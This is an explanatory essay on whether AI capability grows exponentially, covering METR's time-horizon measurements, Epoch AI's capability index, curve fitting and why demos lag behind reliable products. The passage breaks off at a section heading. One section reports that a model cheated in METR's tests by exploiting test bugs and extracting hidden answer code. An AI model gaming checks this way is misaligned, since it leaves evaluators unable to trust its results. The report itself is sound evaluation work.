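# Is AI progress exponential, and how fast do imperfect demos become reliable products?

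## The argument and the terms it depends on

Large language models are programs that predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. In 2019 the best of them could barely produce a coherent paragraph. Six years later they were writing complex computer programs. People often argue from this record that the models improve exponentially, so they will soon do well the tasks they do badly today, and that those who point to present failures are repeating the mistake once made about chess. Critics reply that impressive AI demonstrations have often taken years to become something people could depend on. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since one is describing how fast the best performance rises and the other how long it takes before people can rely on it.

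### Models, agents and benchmarks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make a language model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model for use. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A model is one part of the system people use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is a language model that has tools and can take many steps towards a goal on its own.

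Reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Helen Toner explains how they are trained in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The model attempts a problem, and training makes similar steps more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong. The number of attempts is limited by how many graders a company can pay if people check the answers, or by computing power if a computer does. Developers have trained reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and programming mainly because proof checkers and software tests can grade the work.

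A task is checkable if a computer can quickly mark its result right or wrong. Some tasks with definite answers don't qualify, such as Toner's example of a chemical synthesis, which either works or doesn't but takes a laboratory experiment to check. A poem that must fit certain constraints has no single right answer, but the constraints are easy to check.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and benchmarks consist almost entirely of checkable tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: agreement about what a good solution is, checking within seconds, checking many solutions at once, little noise in the verdict, and a score that ranks solutions by quality. Wei observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four.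 Models have solved most of these benchmarks, which Wei takes as support for a "verifier's law", under which AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. But a task that nobody can grade easily seldom becomes a benchmark, so slow progress on it would not appear in benchmark results.

### Four premises

The argument for rapid progress has four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

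1. **Capability grows exponentially.** Benchmark trends bear on this, along with curve fitting and studies of what drives progress.
2. **Present failures are early points on that curve.** The evidence here is whether the tasks models fail at go on to improve, and how fast. Records of real work matter most, because they include tasks that are hard to check.
3. **A working demo therefore soon becomes a dependable product.** The mathematics of reliability, tests of it, and the histories of earlier products bear on this.
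4. **People who said machines would never do a task have usually been wrong.** Testing this takes dated predictions, scored against what happened.

Prominent researchers make the argument in public. Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, compared talk of stagnation in AI with early reactions to COVID-19. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he complained that commentators kept treating the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made its scale obvious. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away. The "end" in that title means arrival at expert level, not a slowdown.

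The claim that present failures are early points on a curve contains two easily confused ideas. The first is that a failure today does not show a permanent limit. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes a good case for this. A 2016 table of AI capabilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, the capabilities that stood out nine years later. The second idea is that the failing task is on the same curve as the tasks that are improving, so the curve can be used to predict when AI will succeed at it. Erdil's essay does not support this. Erdil thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. For those, Erdil reasons instead from the computing power and data that a human brain needs. In March 2025 that gave a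 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, before an adjustment that Erdil expected to raise the figure significantly.

There is also a positive reason to expect different tasks to improve at different speeds. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) compares AI progress with manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as production grows, but more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors or solar panels. For AI, much depends on two things Toner singles out: how many more kinds of task developers can learn to grade automatically, and how far training on graded tasks improves performance on everything else. Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small share of what people want from AI, but that training on graded tasks would improve other abilities enough for small, hand-made sets of examples to cover much of the rest.

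A fair count of mistaken predictions about AI has to include those of both sceptics and enthusiasts. The sceptics' errors are the well-known ones, and the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, may hide how often they were wrong. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that over 15 years in the field he had many times heard very reputable people give timelines that proved too fast.

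### Growth curves and doubling times

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b the yearly gain and t the time in years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, y = a × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. One simple form is y = a × 2^(t/d + ct²), with c greater than zero. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, y = L / (1 + 2^((m − t)/d)). It begins almost exactly like an exponential with doubling time d, passes an inflection point at time m, halfway to its ceiling L, and then levels off towards L.

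In the table all four curves start at 1 and gain roughly 1 in the first year.

| Growth | Formula used | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| Faster than exponential | 2^(t + 0.1t²) | 1 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 181 | about 21,600 |
| Logistic | 33 / (1 + 2^(5 − t)) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 16.5 | 29.3 |

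After three years the logistic curve has reached 6.6 and the exponential 8, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. After eight years the exponential is almost nine times higher. It is therefore hard to tell from early data which curve a technology is following. Knowing that growth must level off some day doesn't help much either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) notes that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but not necessarily at the moment someone is analysing it.

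The word "accelerating" is ambiguous here. It can mean that the absolute gains are growing, which happens even when the doubling time is constant. For example, a quantity that doubles every seven months goes from 1 to 2 in one seven-month period and later from 8 to 16 in another, a gain eight times as large. In the stronger sense, progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

The two look different on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications. Steady exponential growth is a straight line, and growth with a shrinking doubling time is a line that bends upwards. Understanding AI describes how a single result made many people think the line was bending. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was above the earlier trend, with an estimated ability to complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. That was twice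 the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. One point above the line is weak evidence that the slope has changed, though several in a row would be much stronger.

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time for ten doublings |
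|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 10 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 times | 3 years |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | 2.5 years |

Kucharski recommends two rules of thumb in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. One is that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, which is why the last column is included. The other, the rule of 72, is that something growing by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods, so a quantity growing by 10% a month doubles in a little over seven months.

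Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to yearly growth. A New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026 reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. That change raises the yearly growth factor from 3.3 to between 8 and 16.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

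A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. A benchmark score that starts at 5% and doubles every seven months reaches 100% after about two and a half years, and it can't rise further even if the model keeps improving. A score may therefore flatten only because the model already answers nearly every question correctly. According to Second Thoughts, models master each benchmark soon after it appears and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line across benchmarks.

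Even in the middle of the range, equal increases in a score may not reflect equal increases in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a broad improvement in mathematical skill or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems.

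Some researchers try to estimate the ability underlying benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for each model computed statistically from many benchmarks. Gregory Lewis (2026) gives the formula in *General capability*: score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

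Suppose that α is 1 and that a model's capability starts one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year. Its yearly scores will be 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, which trace an S-curve. Its successes per failure will be 0.37, 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which is exponential growth. Capability itself rises in a straight line. All three describe the same progress, and the straight line is no more fundamental than the others, because it follows from Epoch's choice of σ. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

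The same thing happens with the best-known chart in this debate, which shows the time horizons of AI models as measured by the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Lewis found that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's set of tasks, so a steady rise in the score and an exponential rise in the time horizon describe the same trend. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all previous AI progress measured in minutes, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings.

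Lewis finds the first reading absurd and suspects that the exponential comes from people, who need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. Lizka is more comfortable with time horizons, because hours of work are a real quantity in a way that points on a mixed set of questions are not. Employers do pay by the hour, which gives this view some support. But as Lewis points out, an agent that can finish an eight-hour test task cannot necessarily do a day's work, and the chart covers only a particular kind of task. One can therefore test the claim that AI is improving exponentially only after naming the quantity, because the claim can be true of time horizons and false of test scores for the same models in the same year.

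### Demo and product

A demo shows a system succeeding on chosen examples, while a product has to handle every input its users bring, including the odd, careless and hostile ones. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records Karpathy's version in programmers' shorthand: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In a language such as Python, "any" is true if at least one case passes, and "all" only if every case does. No number of good runs quite proves that a product works, because the next user may bring something new. Karpathy learned this from a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in 2014, after which he thought self-driving was very close.

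"Every input" is too strict if taken literally, because people depend on many things that sometimes fail. They need a failure rate low enough for the stakes, and Karpathy told Patel that the gap between demo and product is widest where failure does the most harm. He put driving in that class, along with production software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. Programming for fun is mostly outside it. The premise that demos soon become products may therefore hold for some uses of a model and fail for other uses of the same model.

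Benchmarks fall somewhere between the two. Their designers choose the tasks, as in a demo, but they use many tasks and fix the scoring in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

People dispute whether self-driving is a fair guide to language models. Patel objected to Karpathy that engineers spent much of self-driving's development on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Putting a model to work in a new field might then be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take a decade. Karpathy agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything that touches the physical world. But he was not sure how much of that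 competence models already had, and he thought general software engineering had more places for mistakes to occur than driving does.

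## Benchmark trends: the length of task AI can finish

METR's chart of time horizons is the most often cited evidence for exponential progress in AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and split off from another AI safety group in 2023. According to The Indian Express, its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the large AI companies give it no cash but do give it free computing credits in return for help testing their models.

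### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. The rest take from a minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the person writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

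METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow person distorts it less. For 21 tasks with no human times, they used researchers' estimates.

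Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and a program scored each attempt. On tasks with a score instead of a pass or fail, an attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses for its index. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

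OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The 50% horizon gives h = 137 minutes. For the curve to pass through 80% at 25 minutes, β(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. The two logarithms differ by 2.45, so β is about 0.57, and h and β together determine the rest of the curve.

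| Time the task takes a person | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 17 minutes | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's predicted success rate | 94% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 26% |

Each time the task doubles in length, GPT-5's ratio of successes to failures falls by about 43%.

A 50% horizon partly reflects which tasks a model can do at all, not only its chance of success on each one. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its current estimates, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

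A time horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a set of separate short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem, does count as a long task.

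### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The first results covered 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a set with too many easy ones raises every model's horizon but leaves the slope roughly unchanged.

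Misjudging every horizon by the same factor also changes forecasts less than one might expect. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, the line would be 3.3 doublings too high, and forecasts based on it would be about 23 months too early.

The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizons, every 204 days, but were four to six times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) equates that gap to a wait of about 14 months between AI doing a task half the time and doing it 80% of the time. Individual models can depart from that pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports first estimates for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Compared with GPT-5, the 50% horizon had more than doubled but the 80% horizon had hardly moved, so in the formula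 h rose and β fell. This is only one pair of noisy estimates, though, and over the six years the two horizons grew together.

Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by the reasoning model o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. Some of the growth in time horizons therefore seems to come from models getting better at recovering from their mistakes, which matters more the longer a task runs.

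In January 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53, which raised the total to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, down from 109. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

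That change came from re-testing 14 existing models on revised tasks. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Revising the tasks alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth. METR accepts that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them, so differences of a few weeks between doubling times from this chart are too small to mean much.

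Soon afterwards, the tasks began to be too easy for the models. The table gives METR's January estimates and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures reported in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
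| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (later 4.9) | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little data to limit the upper end of the estimate. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, in a remark Lee quotes. At one doubling every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress, so this result is compatible with either a sharp acceleration or none. The central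 estimate, 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026, also changed after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model's result at roughly 16 hours. The model therefore reached the top of the scale, and the current tasks can't reliably measure how far past it the model might go.

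The next leading model caused a different problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

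- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- about 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considered none of these estimates robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the pace of recent years. The rule for scoring cheating now changes the estimate more than a new generation of models does.

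Kwa and colleagues also forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029 if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, and the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 pointed to about 2027. The 12-hour horizon of February 2026 is 3.8 doublings short of 167 hours. At one doubling every 4.6 months, AI would reach that horizon in the summer of 2027, much closer to the faster forecast.

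### Harder tasks, and tasks without an answer key

METR's *February 2026 progress report* explained that it needed longer tasks because most of those behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. An update followed on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that METR found some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, close to the 131 days METR had measured for models since 2023.

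The result matters mainly because the earlier set could no longer show whether growth was continuing. If the old line had been about to flatten just above 16 hours, harder tasks were the way to find out. (Two weeks earlier METR had estimated, in a study that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times.)

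The update also includes tests of models' judgement on tasks relevant to whether AI could take over AI research. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks.

In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is METR's own daily work. It involves deciding what is worth measuring and how a test might mislead, and no program can score the result. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the models had improved. METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than usefulness to METR, since no design was useful.

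In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The task was one of five on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, a collection of arguments that people have rated. Unlike a programming task, this kind of task has no answer key, so a model succeeds to the extent that its ratings match good human judgement.

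Models did worse than people on both tasks, but nobody can turn these results into a doubling time. The grades for evaluation design are only a few words long, and going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year might be a large or small advance. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall was no surprise and that the field needs much more work of this kind.

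The update therefore supports the premise that AI capability grows exponentially on software tasks that a program can check. It gives much weaker support to the premise that today's failures are early points on the same curve, because AI's judgement is improving but shows no clear curve yet.

### Objections to the chart

Critics have challenged almost every step of the method. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would move the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time, but an error that affects only the long tasks, or only the recent models, would change the doubling time. Other objections would leave the chart as it is but limit what anyone can conclude from it.

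**METR has few long tasks and mostly estimates how long they take people.** METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. It acknowledges this and has responded by building more long tasks. Errors in the estimates would distort the measured growth rate, because long tasks determine the scores of recent models and have no effect on GPT-4's. If people could do these tasks in half the estimated time, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 6 hours instead of 12, and the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.2 months instead of 4.6. Growth would still look exponential, and the doubling time would still be shorter than the original seven months. The estimates would have to be wrong by much more than a factor of two to undo the trend, but a smaller error could easily create or hide a recent acceleration.

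Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR's results rest on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR describes these human testers as skilled professionals, most of them from universities in the world's top 100. This is evidence that they were competent, but hardly any evidence that they were typical. The sample is also small. On tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR took its times from those alone, which gives an average of three or four usable times per task.

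So Witkin has reason to doubt the hours on the vertical axis. But a biased sample of people would mostly lengthen or shorten all the horizons by about the same factor, and this matters less the faster the trend is. If the horizon doubles every four months, even a tenfold error shifts the dates by only about 13 months. METR's human testers succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or about 51%, so their success rate was close to the 50% threshold used for AI.

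METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people with no prior context, while most professionals know the code, the colleagues and the history of what they are working on. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this context matters using real issues from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

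METR does not dispute this. It advises treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. If the same ratio held for Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour tasks would take someone who already knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. An employer who takes "12 hours" to mean a day and a half of an experienced employee's time is overestimating the model severalfold.

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and the evidence for this comes from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that machine-scored tests leave out the messiness of real work, so the chart overestimates both what models can do in practice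 and how fast they are improving.

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this and rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no plateau on the messier ones. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when their output is judged as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

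METR concedes that its tasks make models look better than they would be at most jobs, but argues that the trend holds anyway. That argument depends on its messier tasks, which all still came with a scoring program, so even they were tidy compared with ordinary office work. The poor results on designing evaluations come from outside that range of messiness, where METR has no trend line.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any two hours of intellectual work. It has since estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differ greatly in length. Across all economically valuable tasks, it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude.

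Doubling times give a way to estimate how soon AI will do well what it does badly now. If models' horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software, they are 6.6 doublings behind. They will reach today's software level in a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and in nearly four years if it doubles every seven. The recent speed in software may not carry over to other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks.

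**Human time as a measure of difficulty.** In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call the premise of METR's graph flawed, starting with its vertical axis, which measures a problem's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it. They do praise the care that went into the tasks. One of these, a payment-processing program with awkward rules about time zones and currencies, takes human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Marcus and Davis also object that METR's blog and social media posts left out the paper's careful qualifications, after which other people extended the trend to messy intellectual work of every kind.

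Across METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates, so tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models. This relationship fails elsewhere. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions that simple spatial reasoning can be hard for models, and notes that other tasks would take people an extremely long time and an AI very little. A claim like "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" is therefore true only for a specified collection of tasks. METR also reports that an exponential fits its horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does.

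## Curve fitting: exponential, levelling off or faster than exponential

METR compared its exponential only with a straight line and a hyperbola. In 2026 two groups of researchers fitted other curves to much the same data. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up in 2024, while three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that it might already be levelling off.

### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

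In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability:

- its own index, the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code and a program scores how accurately that code classifies data

On each scale a straight line means a steady pace. For the time horizon, which enters as a logarithm, that is ordinary exponential growth.

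| Curve | Formula (t is time) | Progress if the curve is right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Line with a possible break | One change of slope, if the data call for it | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
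| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at date t₀ |

None of these curves levels off towards a ceiling, and Epoch did not include a logistic curve, which would. The two with separate line segments could still have shown a slowdown, because the later slope can be lower than the earlier one.

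A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. For the time horizon, it first fitted all eight curves to models released up to January 2024 and measured each curve's error on models released in the next six months. It then added one model, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the data. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch also ran the comparison on four versions of each data set.

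The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, followed by growth two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch doesn't commit to a precise growth rate. Its data cannot distinguish a single speed-up in 2024, followed by a shorter but constant doubling time, from a pace that keeps rising.

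This result relies partly on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have separated reasoning models from the rest, because nobody had released one yet. Two lines predict well once the break is visible, but the earlier line would not have helped anyone predict the break.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch warns that the speed-up on the other three, all in areas where developers can train models against automatic checks, may not extend to tasks without such checks. The speed-up may be even more limited than that, because a program also marks WeirdML's answers, yet progress there did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not concentrated on in reinforcement learning. Even where answers can be checked automatically, a speed-up may therefore depend on developers training for that kind of work. But Epoch had only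 about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

In September, Epoch AI estimated that leading reasoning models were gaining 14 ECI points a year and leading non-reasoning models 6. By mid-August 2026 its trend line had reached 164.5, while the best model to date, Claude Fable 5, had scored 162.5 in June. Epoch's 90% range for the next leading model was about 161 to 170, so a two-point gap isn't evidence of a slowdown. The scores don't show a second speed-up either.

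The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving its own successors), concedes that Anthropic's public models could fit an unchanged pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. But with Anthropic's unreleased models included, the estimated pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one.

### What a step on the ECI means

The ECI formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope. Epoch starts with only the scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduce them. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

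Suppose every slope is 1. On an easy benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On a harder benchmark, B scores only 27%, which puts that benchmark one unit above B. Model C scores 73% on the harder benchmark, which puts C one unit above the benchmark and four units above A. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can't conclude from these scores that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

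The distances in this example come from the logistic function that Epoch chose, so a straight line on the ECI is not evidence against exponential growth. ECI points can be roughly converted into doublings of the time horizon. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126 and a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and a time horizon of about 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings in 29 points, or a little under four points per doubling. At that rate, six points a year is one doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 points a year is one every 3.2 months. These are close to the older and the recent trends on METR's chart.

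A change of slope is harder to attribute to the scale, but the scale could still produce one. Many of the benchmarks that appeared around 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If these tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the older tests separated earlier models, and the formula only partly corrects for this, steady progress would appear to speed up once models were measured on the newer tests. METR's task set has a similar transition from one-step tasks to longer ones. The agreement between the two measures is still evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but they may share this flaw.

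### A logistic curve with a ceiling below five hours

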